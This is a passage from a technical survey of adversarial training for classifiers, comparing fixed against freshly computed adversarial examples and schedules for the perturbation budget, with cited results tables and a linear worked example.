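| Clean, (0.6, 0.5) | −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4 | Positive |
| Frozen copy, (0.3, 0.8) | −0.3 + 1.6 = 1.3 | Positive |
| Fresh attack, (0.9, 0.2) | −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5 | Negative |

The classifier now classifies all its training data correctly, and the stored copy is easier for it to classify than the clean input. A fresh attack reverses the direction of the stored alteration by raising the first value and lowering the second, and the classifier misclassifies the result.

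Further training on the frozen copy helps little. With a learning rate of 1, one step on it changes the weights to about (−0.94, 2.17) and raises the worst-case score only from −0.5 to −0.41. One step on the fresh attack changes the weights to about (−0.44, 2.12) and raises the worst-case score to 0.03, so no alteration within the budget succeeds.

For a linear classifier, the worst alteration depends only on the signs of the weights, so a frozen attack remains the worst one until a weight changes sign. The training step in the previous section moved the weights from (2, −1) to (2.16, −0.56) without changing either sign, so recomputing the attack would have produced the same copy. In a neural network, the signs of the gradient can differ between inputs and change during training, and the developer can't read them directly from the weights.

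Training on this input and its frozen copy alone would never move the weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), because every step increases both weights. Other training examples would have to lower the first weight. The arithmetic proves that a model can fit a fixed set perfectly and still be vulnerable, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

### The argument for fresh attacks

The argument is that an attacker will face the finished model and can choose alterations that suit it, so the developer should train against the alterations that are worst for the model's final parameters. This is convincing for a white-box attacker. An attacker without such access relies on attacks transferring from other models, so a set of such attacks may be closer to what the defender will meet.

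The next premise is that training changes which alterations are worst. If it doesn't, a stored attack is as good as a new one. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9 per cent of digits under fresh FGSM attacks and 19.6 per cent under FGSM attacks computed on an ordinarily trained network. The latter did slightly more damage, but this is weak evidence against the premise, because training against a single-step attack can make the attack itself less effective.

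A third premise is that a model can learn to resist old attacks without becoming robust to other attacks within the perturbation budget. The linear example shows this is possible, and the experiments below show it happening in much larger models.

Training on new attacks has to remove weaknesses faster than it creates them, or the model could cycle between weaknesses indefinitely. Fresh attacks do not guarantee success, since single-step training can collapse through catastrophic overfitting even though it recomputes every attack. Fresh attacks are therefore most useful when they are strong enough to find the model's current errors.

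### The case for a fixed set

A fixed set takes much less computation. Attacking each image once with ten-step PGD and then training on the stored copies for 30 epochs takes 10 + 30 = 40 forward and backward passes per image, or 70 if every epoch also includes the clean images, compared with 330 for fresh attacks. Some attacks are too slow to generate fresh for every batch. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) considered it infeasible to repeat their text attacks at every training step, because these can query the model thousands of times for one example.

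A stored set also makes experiments easier to repeat, because two developers can train different models on the same inputs. Marchiori and Conti note that fine-tuning works with any trained model, so a company can apply it to a detector it already has. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, say that sharing a dataset is more flexible than sharing a robust model. The recipient can choose the network design and software, and the dataset can be as small as a tenth of the original.

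Viti (2026), in a thesis on car-network detectors, raises a concern about stability, since fresh attacks follow a decision boundary that moves at every update. Early in training, the model has learned little, so attacks on it may not be useful. Later attacks may become too specialised to the model's current state. Attacks from a fixed, well-trained model are informative from the first batch and give training a consistent target. However, the model being trained can memorise a fixed set, and the set's quality is limited by the model that produced it.

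### From renewed pools to attacks on other models

Researchers have renewed attacks during training since they first studied adversarial examples in neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the original training data. They likened this to hard-negative mining, in which developers of vision systems retrain a model with more emphasis on the examples it gets wrong.

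The aim was better accuracy on ordinary test data, not a defence. With adversarial training, a small network for recognising handwritten digits reached a test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent using a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3 per cent using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The gain appeared only when the attacks also targeted the outputs of the network's internal layers and the results were used to train the layers above. Each attack required a slow optimisation, which limited further experiments.

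In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical to generate new attacks at every update with FGSM, which needs only one gradient. They too found that adversarial training reduced errors on clean digits. Their network's test error fell from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, and a larger network averaged 0.78 per cent. They also tested whether random noise of the same size would work. Networks trained with it still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of FGSM images, depending on the type of noise, about the same as the 89.4 per cent without adversarial training. So the alterations have to exploit a model's weaknesses, though this experiment doesn't show that they must be generated from the model being trained.

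In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) argued that training attacks can work better when they don't come from the model being trained. A model trained on its own single-step attacks can distort its gradients instead of becoming robust. They found signs of this in an ImageNet network trained on fresh single-step attacks, which misclassified 26.6 per cent of images under the same kind of attack. The error rose to 64.8 per cent when the attacker used half the budget on a random step and half on a gradient step. Two gradient steps produced a lower error of 58.3 per cent, so the network's gradients close to the input were less useful to an attacker than a random direction.

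Their remedy was to take some of the attacks from other networks that were already trained and whose parameters stayed fixed. For each batch, the program attacked either the current model or one of these fixed models, chosen at random. The table gives error rates in per cent for the same network design, with ε = 16/256. For transferred attacks, it gives the highest error from 20 attacks computed on three networks not used in training.

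| Source of the training attacks | Attacks from the current model | Clean images | Single-step attack on the model itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Current model only | All | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Current model and two static models | One third | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Current model and three static models | One quarter | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

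As the share of fresh attacks falls, the network becomes more vulnerable to a single-step attack on itself and less vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models. Adding the third static model barely improved robustness to transferred attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues credited most of the gain to separating the attacks from the model being trained rather than to greater variety. Clean accuracy fell slightly, and training took longer to converge.

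The method won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not query the defended models. It did not protect against multi-step white-box attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that later, more elaborate transferred attacks also reduced its accuracy. Static sources are thus a reasonable choice against an attacker who must rely on transfer, and they can repair single-step training. In the same year, Mądry and colleagues addressed the weakness of single-step attacks by keeping the attacks fresh and using more steps.

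### Fixed sets under new attacks

Jia and Liang tested a fixed set on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a model answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Their attack, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph is John Elway. After AddSent added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

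They generated one such sentence for each training example and trained a neural network called BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which here measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Training data | Score on unaltered paragraphs | Score under AddSent | Score under AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
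| Original examples only | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Original and altered examples | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

AddSentMod, a modified attack, puts the extra sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". These changes removed almost all the benefit of the training. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

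This experiment avoids two of the confounds in the car study, because the model was trained from scratch and kept its clean data. But it doesn't directly show that fresh attacks would have worked better. The program that wrote the training sentences used rules that did not depend on the model, so running it again in every epoch would have produced the same sentences. The training set needed more varied sentences, so recomputing the attack would have helped only if the attack could produce them.

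Later researchers varied the distracting sentences. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes AddSent-Diverse, a version of the attack with more diverse sentences that give the model fewer superficial clues to learn. *Power in Numbers* (2024) extends the idea by using a language model to write five distracting sentences for each question and fine-tuning a small network on sets with up to five of them per example. Both approaches make the fixed set more varied but don't adapt it to the current model.

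Researchers have tested this more directly on images by computing a new attack on the retrained model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, studied single alterations that change a classifier's label on most images. They computed ten of them for a trained ImageNet network, then fine-tuned it for five epochs, adding one of the ten to each training image with a probability of one half. Before fine-tuning, a universal alteration of at most ten intensity levels changed the label on 93.7 per cent of validation images. A new one, computed for the fine-tuned network, still changed the label on 76.2 per cent. The training data still included clean images, and the error on clean images rose only slightly.

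They then renewed the pool by computing ten more alterations for the fine-tuned network, and trained for another five epochs. A new attack succeeded on 80.0 per cent of images, and neither this round nor later ones brought the rate below 76.2 per cent. The first result supports the case for fresh attacks, since the network remained largely vulnerable to an attack it had not seen. The second suggests that occasional renewal may not be enough, at least with ten alterations shared among all images.

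Fixed data can do better when researchers design them for robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes training images rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images gave a CIFAR-10 classifier 48.2 per cent robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 21.9 per cent at 0.5, compared with 82.5 and 70.9 per cent for adversarial training. Wu and colleagues reached 59.5 per cent under AutoAttack at 0.25 by adjusting the images until a classifier trained on them resisted attacks. Their program attacks the current classifier with PGD for every batch while it builds the dataset, so the method still needs fresh attacks, but the dataset's maker computes them rather than the person training on it.

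Some of the robustness gained from training on a fixed adversarial set is illusory. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) found high accuracy under PGD in models trained normally on such data, but attributed it to obfuscated gradients, which give an attacker poor directions for finding the model's errors without removing them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports limited robustness under an L-infinity AutoAttack and concludes that data are not enough without also changing how the model is trained.

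### Between fixed and fresh

Attacks can be more or less current. If a pool is renewed every N updates, its attacks are at most N updates old. Szegedy and colleagues continually replaced part of their pool, so it held attacks of many ages, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaced all of theirs after five epochs. Methods such as ATTA store old perturbations but improve them on the current model before use. Some developers of language models similarly refresh pools of adversarial prompts.

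A program can also compute attacks for every batch against a source model that never changes. Viti attacks a frozen "teacher", a detector trained on ordinary data, and uses the results to help train a second detector, the "student". The attacks are newly computed, but they do not adapt to the student's weaknesses. If the attack has no random element and ε and the inputs stay the same, it produces identical alterations in every epoch. The developer could have stored them in advance, as Tramèr and colleagues noted of the gradients of their static models. Random starts or a changing ε make the attacks more varied, but they still target the teacher.

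Viti also reimplemented the car-network method in a form that makes comparison easier. Both versions average the loss over the clean input and one altered copy for each type of attack:

Loss = [ L(clean input) + Σ L(attacked copies) ] / (1 + number of attack types)

With four types of attack, the clean input has a fifth of the weight in both versions. The main difference is whether the program attacks the teacher or the model in training. The second version also updates ε, so two of the four changes remain.

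### Fine-tuning and "online" training

Writers sometimes use "fine-tuning" as the opposite of "online" adversarial training, as the car study does, but fine-tuning means starting from a trained model, whether the attacks are fresh or fixed. A developer can fine-tune a finished classifier on fresh attacks, with or without clean data, or train a new classifier from scratch on a fixed set, as Jia and Liang did.

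"Online" training can mean two things. Marchiori and Conti use the term when the program generates attacks during training, and a detector trained this way may never change after its release. Viti also calls the teacher's attacks "online" because the program computes them during training, even though they never adapt to the student. In machine learning more generally, online training often means updating a model as new data arrive, so a detector would be retrained after deployment on traffic from the field. A developer could do that with a fixed adversarial set, fresh attacks or no attacks. Marchiori and Conti also use "online processing" to mean that a detector examines packets as they arrive.

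## Schedules for raising the perturbation budget

In most adversarial training, ε stays the same from the first batch to the last. A budget schedule changes it during training, and one equation covers the common types:

ε(t) = α(t) · ε_max

Here t is the number of epochs completed, including fractions of an epoch, and ε_max is the full budget. The function α(t) gives the share of that budget in use at time t. It is unrelated to the attack's step size, which earlier sections also called α.

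### Five families of schedule

| Schedule | α(t) |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Linear warm-up | min(1, t/D) |
| Delay, then linear rise | 0 until t = S, then min(1, (t − S)/D) |
| Within-epoch ramp | t − ⌊t⌋ |
| Periodic | min(1, (t mod P)/D) |

D is the length of the rise in epochs, S is the length of the delay, and P is the time between restarts. The term ⌊t⌋ is t rounded down, so t − ⌊t⌋ is the fraction of the current epoch that has passed, while t mod P is the time since the last restart.

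The next table applies the formulas to a 50-epoch run with a maximum ε of 8/255. It uses D = 20, S = 10 and P = 25, and gives ε in intensity levels (multiples of 1/255).

| Schedule | Epoch 5 | Epoch 15 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 35 | Epoch 45 | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Linear warm-up | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Delay, then linear rise | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
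| Within-epoch ramp | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 4 |
| Periodic | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |

With 391 batches per epoch, the within-epoch ramp reaches 2 levels at about batch 98, 4 at batch 196 and 8 at the last batch, then drops back to near zero. One reading of the disputed formula in Marchiori and Conti's car study gives this kind of ramp.

For a delayed schedule that reaches its maximum before the run ends, the average share of the budget is 1 − (S + D/2)/T, where T is the length of the run. In the example, this is 1 − 20/50, or 60 per cent. If such a model has higher clean accuracy than one trained at a constant 8/255, this may be partly because it was trained on weaker attacks. A run at a constant 4.8/255, the same average budget, would be a useful control, though not an equivalent one, because the delayed schedule spends its last 20 epochs at the full budget.

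Ten-step PGD needs the same number of gradients at ε = 1/255 as at 8/255, so a schedule saves computation only while ε is zero and the program can skip the attack. Ten epochs without attacks reduce the 50-epoch run from 550 forward and backward passes per image to 450.

The step size has to scale with the budget, since a step that suits ε = 8 is too long at ε = 1. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, set the step to a quarter of the current budget.

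### Published versions

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) applies warm-up to the perturbation budget, an idea taken from learning rates, which developers often raise gradually at the start of training. Its linear schedule runs between two chosen endpoints, which may fall outside the range from zero to the target budget, and the program clips the result to that range. For example, a line from −4 to 16 levels over 50 epochs, clipped to between 0 and 8, stays at zero for 10 epochs, rises for 20 and then stays at 8. This is the delayed schedule in the table. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) uses the same kind of schedule, a "two-hinge linear scheduler", to fine-tune models that start without robustness.

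A cosine schedule replaces the straight line with a smooth curve:

α(t) = ½ · (1 − cos(πt/D)), for t up to D

A quarter of the way through the rise, the budget has reached 1.2 levels, compared with 2 for a linear rise. The curve is symmetrical, so the average budget over the rise is still half the maximum.

The periodic version in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* splits a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run into three periods, with restarts after epochs 100 and 150. Each restart resets both the learning rate and ε. The models saved at the end of each period make predictions as an ensemble. The table gives error rates in per cent for one network architecture at ε = 8/255, under a 100-step attack that tunes its own step size.

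| Budget | Learning-rate restarts and three models | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | 18.62 | 57.26 |
| Linear | No | 18.55 | 55.69 |
| Constant | Yes | 21.00 | 50.29 |
| Linear, restarted | Yes | 20.26 | 49.73 |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the learning-rate restarts and from combining three models. Together these lower robust error by about seven points with a constant budget, and restarting ε as well lowers it by only about another half point.

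A schedule can also temporarily exceed its final budget. Ye and colleagues tested one, called Curious, that rises to 10/255 by epoch 70 and then drops to 8/255, alongside a linear warm-up over 60 epochs. They used CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 of its labels, and a separately trained model labelled the remaining images. With a constant budget, the network's accuracy was 82.65 per cent on clean images and 50.68 per cent under AutoAttack. Linear warm-up gave 83.28 and 50.66 per cent, and Curious gave 82.54 and 50.85 per cent. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.18 points. The warm-up's gain in clean accuracy is probably real but small, and neither schedule changed robustness much.

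### Clocks and feedback

All the schedules so far set ε from the time alone, so a developer could write out every value before training begins. Other rules set ε according to how the current model responds to an attack, so the value can differ between images and between runs.

Researchers use "adaptive" for two kinds of perturbation budget. Marchiori and Conti use it for a budget that rises as training proceeds, while others use it for budgets that depend on whether an attack succeeds. Calling a budget "adaptive" therefore doesn't imply that it depends on the detector's results.

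Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, raised ε within each attack until the model misclassified the image or the attack reached 50 steps. On CIFAR-10, ε started at 0.01 and grew by a factor of 1.5 every five steps, to a maximum of 0.38. On MNIST, it started at 0.1 and grew by a factor of 1.4, to a maximum of about 2.1. Each new attack started again from the minimum ε, regardless of what the image had withstood before.

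These values of ε are not comparable with the L-infinity budgets used elsewhere in the literature, because Wong and colleagues measured perturbations by how much brightness moves between pixels and how far. A budget of 0.1 allows an attacker to move 10 per cent of an image's total brightness by one pixel.

They wanted to avoid both a "robustness cliff", where a model trained at one budget fails against a slightly larger one, and training on alterations too large for any model to resist. Adversarial training with this rule raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 0.1 from 3 to 76 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.7 to 80.7 per cent. They reported no comparison with a fixed budget, so the experiment supports adversarial training against this type of alteration but does not show whether the growing ε helped.

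### A budget for each training example

Some images lie closer than others to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) observes that on CIFAR-10 a budget of eight levels is too large for some images, which lowers accuracy, and needlessly small for others. It therefore gives each image its own budget.

Customized Adversarial Training, which Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, introduced, finds these budgets by trial and error. Every image i starts with a budget εᵢ of zero. Each time the image comes up, the program takes these steps:

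1. It attacks the image with a budget of εᵢ + η, where η is a small constant.
2. If the model still gives the correct label, εᵢ grows by η. If the attack succeeds, εᵢ stays the same.
3. It trains the model on the altered image in either case, so the search needs no extra attacks.

Cheng and colleagues used η = 0.005, or about 1.3 levels, and capped εᵢ at 8/255. Suppose the attack on an image fails at 1.3 and 2.6 levels but succeeds at 3.8. The image's budget stays at 2.6, and the program tries 3.8 again in the next epoch. If every attack on an image fails, its budget reaches the cap after seven epochs. An image's budget never falls, even if later training makes the model more vulnerable on that image.

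The method also softens the labels, because a model should be less certain about an image close to the boundary. At the full budget, it takes about 31 per cent of the weight from the correct label and spreads it randomly over all the classes. When Cheng and colleagues tested each component separately on CIFAR-10, neither the individual budgets nor the softened labels improved robust accuracy significantly, but combining them did.

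Cheng and colleagues' best results came from a wide network, which scored 93.5 per cent on clean images and 73.4 per cent under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3 and 52.7 per cent for standard adversarial training. These scores look very high for 2020, but the same network scored only 61.9 per cent under an attack with a different loss function, which suggests that PGD missed many of the network's errors. Cheng and colleagues did not test it with AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues later argued that training images that barely cross the decision boundary may be fitted too closely to PGD and too weak to protect a model from stronger attacks.

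Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2018, finds the boundary more directly. It searches along a line for the distance at which the label changes and uses that distance as the budget. If the model already misclassifies the clean image, MMA trains on the clean image instead. Cheng and colleagues treat both MMA and instance-adaptive training as special cases of their own method without the softened labels.

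Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, let budgets shrink as well as grow. They train an additional classifier on clean images only and use it to judge how far each attack has gone. Let s be the gap between its probability for the most likely label and its probability for the correct one. The budget for the next epoch is then

new εᵢ = min( ε_max, (ρ/s) · εᵢ )

where ρ is the gap they are willing to allow. With ρ = 0.2 and a current budget of eight levels, a gap of 0.4 cuts the budget to four. If the gap then falls to 0.1, the budget doubles back to eight.

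Yang and Xu raise the perturbation budget ρ at fixed epochs, regardless of how the model is performing. The budget starts at 0.05 and increases late in training, to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 88.3 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 84.7 per cent for standard adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only slightly higher, at 44.3 per cent compared with 43.7 per cent.

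Ye and colleagues also combine a time-based schedule with feedback from the model. The schedule sets the maximum budget for every image, and PGD finds a perturbation within it. The method then searches along the line between the clean and perturbed images for the strongest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary by no more than a set margin. This search takes a few extra forward passes but no new attack.

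Evaluators still test these models with the same budget for every image. An image given a budget of two levels in training is attacked with a budget of eight in the test, so individual budgets help only if what the model learns from other images also makes it robust to the larger attack on this one.

### Changing the search instead of the budget

An attack can become stronger during training even if ε does not change. Curriculum Adversarial Training, which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2018, raises the number of PGD steps instead. It shares the abbreviation CAT with Customized Adversarial Training.

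Adding steps to an attack can have the same effect as raising the budget, until the attack has enough steps to use the whole budget. An attack that starts from the clean image and moves two levels per step needs four steps to use a budget of eight, and further steps only improve the search. If the attack starts from a random point within the budget, even one step can change a pixel by eight levels.

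*Amata* (2020) changes the number and size of the steps together, keeping their product constant. An attack might take two steps of eight levels early in training and eight steps of two levels later. The reasoning is that the loss becomes steeper with respect to the input as training proceeds, so the attack needs smaller steps to find good alterations. Early attacks take less computation, but ε is the same throughout.

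*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) compares several of these options for data in which each label names a class that the image does not belong to. The main method raises ε and the step size together. An alternative raises ε and the number of steps, so an attack that takes ten steps at the full budget would take three steps at a quarter of the budget. This performed about as well on a set of handwritten Japanese characters and needs less computation, but training became unstable in some runs.

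Friendly Adversarial Training, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, stops the PGD search early to find alterations that cross the decision boundary without going far beyond it. Stopping early made the attacks less damaging but did not make the alterations smaller. Yang and Xu found that the altered images still lay at the edge of the budget, as in standard training. In Yang and Xu's CIFAR-10 tests, the method scored 88.3 per cent on clean images and 43.3 per cent under AutoAttack, matching their own method on clean accuracy and trailing it by one point on robustness.

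### Random budgets

Developers can also draw ε at random, as Kurakin and colleagues did on ImageNet. Random draws make a good control for the within-epoch ramp. If ε is drawn uniformly between zero and 8/255, each epoch has the same mix of budgets as under the ramp, with the same average of 4/255, but in a different order. Crediting the ramp's results to the gradual rise therefore requires showing that shuffling the budgets makes them worse.

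Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, compared random and fixed budgets on CIFAR-10. They also built a threat-conditional network (TCN), which takes ε as a second input and uses it to rescale and shift the values inside the network. This adds 4.6 per cent more parameters. They trained the TCN on random budgets from a set of five, drawing zero more often than the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent under 20-step PGD.

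| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| Uniform random ε | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |
| TCN, always given 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
| TCN, given the attacker's ε | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |

Random budgets raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy against attacks at 8/255 by 3.9 points. The budgets did not rise over time in this experiment, so a model can gain clean accuracy from a mixture of weak and strong attacks without a schedule. The loss at 8/255 is consistent with training on that budget less often.

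The last row assumes that the defender knows the attack's budget, which is rarely the case. If the TCN is given ε = 0 and the attack uses 8/255, its accuracy is only 11.68 per cent. The second-to-last row is a fairer comparison, and in it the TCN beats fixed-budget training at every level. On Tiny ImageNet with a wide network, however, the TCN scored 21.82 per cent at 8/255 even when given the correct budget, compared with 39.61 per cent for fixed-budget training.

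### Two preprints on dynamic budgets

Two preprints from 2025 propose setting each image's budget from several measurements at once. Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, call their method DES and use the formula

εₓ = ε_min + λ · σ(x)

where ε_min is the smallest budget, λ sets the range, and σ(x) is a score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of three measurements:

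- The size of the loss gradient with respect to the image, as a sign of how close the image is to the boundary.
- The entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure of the label.
- The variation between three predictions made with different parts of the network switched off at random.

DES gives larger budgets to images near the boundary, whereas Customized Adversarial Training gives them smaller ones. DES rescales the measurements within each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An image's budget therefore depends on how it compares with the others in its batch. Nothing in the formula makes budgets grow during training, so DES is not a rising schedule, despite its name.

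Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training*, replace the weighted average with a small neural network and call the result ADES. They also test the weighted average under the name Static-DES. These are the reported CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, at 8/255:

| Method | Preprint | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
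| Fixed budget | Both | 83.2 | 47.1 | 44.8 |
| DES | *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling* | 85.0 | 55.2 | 53.1 |
| Static-DES | *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling* | 84.5 | 53.4 | 50.8 |
| ADES | *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling* | 85.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 |

DES and Static-DES appear to be the same method on the same type of network, yet their AutoAttack scores differ by 2.3 points, and the ADES preprint does not explain why. The learned network scores 2.5 points higher than Static-DES and 0.2 points higher than the original DES result.

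Neither preprint links to code, gives values for ε_min and λ, or reports the number of runs per experiment. The DES preprint also omits the three weights, so readers cannot calculate the budgets it used. It refers to a figure showing its results at other values of ε but does not include it. Its reference list also credits instance-adaptive training and MMA to the wrong people.

ADES has a more basic problem, because its small network is trained to lower the same worst-case loss as the classifier. A larger budget gives the attacker more options, so increasing the budget can only raise that loss or leave it unchanged. The network can therefore reduce the loss most easily by shrinking every budget towards ε_min, and nothing in the objective prevents this. The preprint nevertheless describes the network as learning to give difficult images larger budgets. Until someone reproduces the results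 with published code, neither preprint is good evidence that dynamic budgets work.

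## Why a rising budget might protect clean accuracy

A rising budget can protect clean accuracy only if training at a constant budget reduces it more than robustness requires. Researchers disagree about how much clean accuracy a model must lose to become robust, and this minimum loss limits what any schedule can achieve.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

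- The strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of many predicts it reliably. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature against the label. The mean becomes −0.03y, and the sign of the average matches the label only 0.1 per cent of the time. The same budget barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95 per cent with or without the attack.

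Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature is correct. When p is 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a clean accuracy of 99 per cent limits robust accuracy to 19 per cent, and 96 per cent limits it to 76 per cent. The limit exists because the attack can give an ordinary negative input the weak features of a positive one, making it indistinguishable from an unaltered positive input whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier can be right about only one of the two, and the ordinary inputs are 19 times as common.

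More training data would not remove this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when they used the full training sets.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

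robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100 per cent because every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50 per cent each.

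Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part of the error:

min over f of E [ φ( f(x) · y ) + max over x′ of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ ) ]

Here f(x) is the classifier's score, x′ is an altered input within the budget, and φ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The left-hand term is small when the clean input gets the correct label. The right-hand term is small when the clean and altered inputs get the same label, even if that label is wrong. A large λ makes the right-hand term almost constant, so training concentrates on clean accuracy. With a small λ, training concentrates on making the two labels match.

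Both constructed examples place inputs with opposite labels within reach of a single attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in 2020 that in standard image collections, images with different labels are more than 2ε apart for the usual budgets ε. A classifier that gives each altered image the label of the nearest original would therefore make no errors on the collection.

Separation within a finite dataset does not guarantee, however, that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs. Tsipras and colleagues' problem has 10,000 weak features of standard deviation 1, so almost any two inputs differ by several units in at least one feature, far more than 2ε = 0.12. A sample from that problem is therefore separated, yet no such classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for a dataset, current networks may owe some of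 their accuracy to fragile features, which robust training would stop them from using.

The trade-off persists in recent methods. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods on CIFAR-10 using the same type of network. MMA had the highest clean accuracy, 85.5 per cent, but the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 37.2 per cent. The paper's own method had the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 51.7 per cent, and a clean accuracy of 82.8 per cent.

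Wang and colleagues also found that some of the attack strength in standard training is unnecessary. They weakened the attacks on training images near the decision boundary, where a budget of 0.8/255 was enough to change the model's predictions. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable budget for these images improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the remaining images severely damaged robustness. On a small residual network, their basic method raised clean accuracy from 82.9 to 83.7 per cent and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7 to 47.9 per cent. Better training can therefore recover some clean accuracy without reducing robustness, but the gain here was about one point.

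### The argument for starting small

The case for raising ε during training has four premises:

1. Strong attacks early in training obstruct learning.
2. Weak attacks do not.
3. What the model learns under weak attacks survives the rise in ε.
4. Training at the full ε at the end is enough for full robustness.

### Strong attacks at the start

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* uses a classifier with a single weight w to explain how a large ε can obstruct learning. Suppose the input is 1 and its label is positive. The score is w, and the worst attack lowers it to w − ε|w|. The cross-entropy loss used earlier then has the following slopes on either side of w = 0.

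| ε | Worst-case score when w is positive | Slope of the loss just below w = 0 | Slope just above w = 0 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w | −0.5 | −0.5 | As large as possible |
| 0.6 | 0.4w | −0.8 | −0.2 | As large as possible |
| 1.2 | −0.2w | −1.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

At ε = 1.2, the attacker can reverse the sign of the input, so any nonzero weight raises the worst-case loss. Training settles at w = 0, a constant classifier that gives every input the same probability. The paper proves that every linear classifier has a budget beyond which all-zero weights are optimal.

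The table also shows a milder problem at smaller budgets. The slope jumps by ε at w = 0, because the worst alteration changes direction there. In a neural network, a tiny change in the parameters can likewise switch the worst alteration and abruptly change the gradient. The paper calls this gradient scattering and bounds it for smooth networks:

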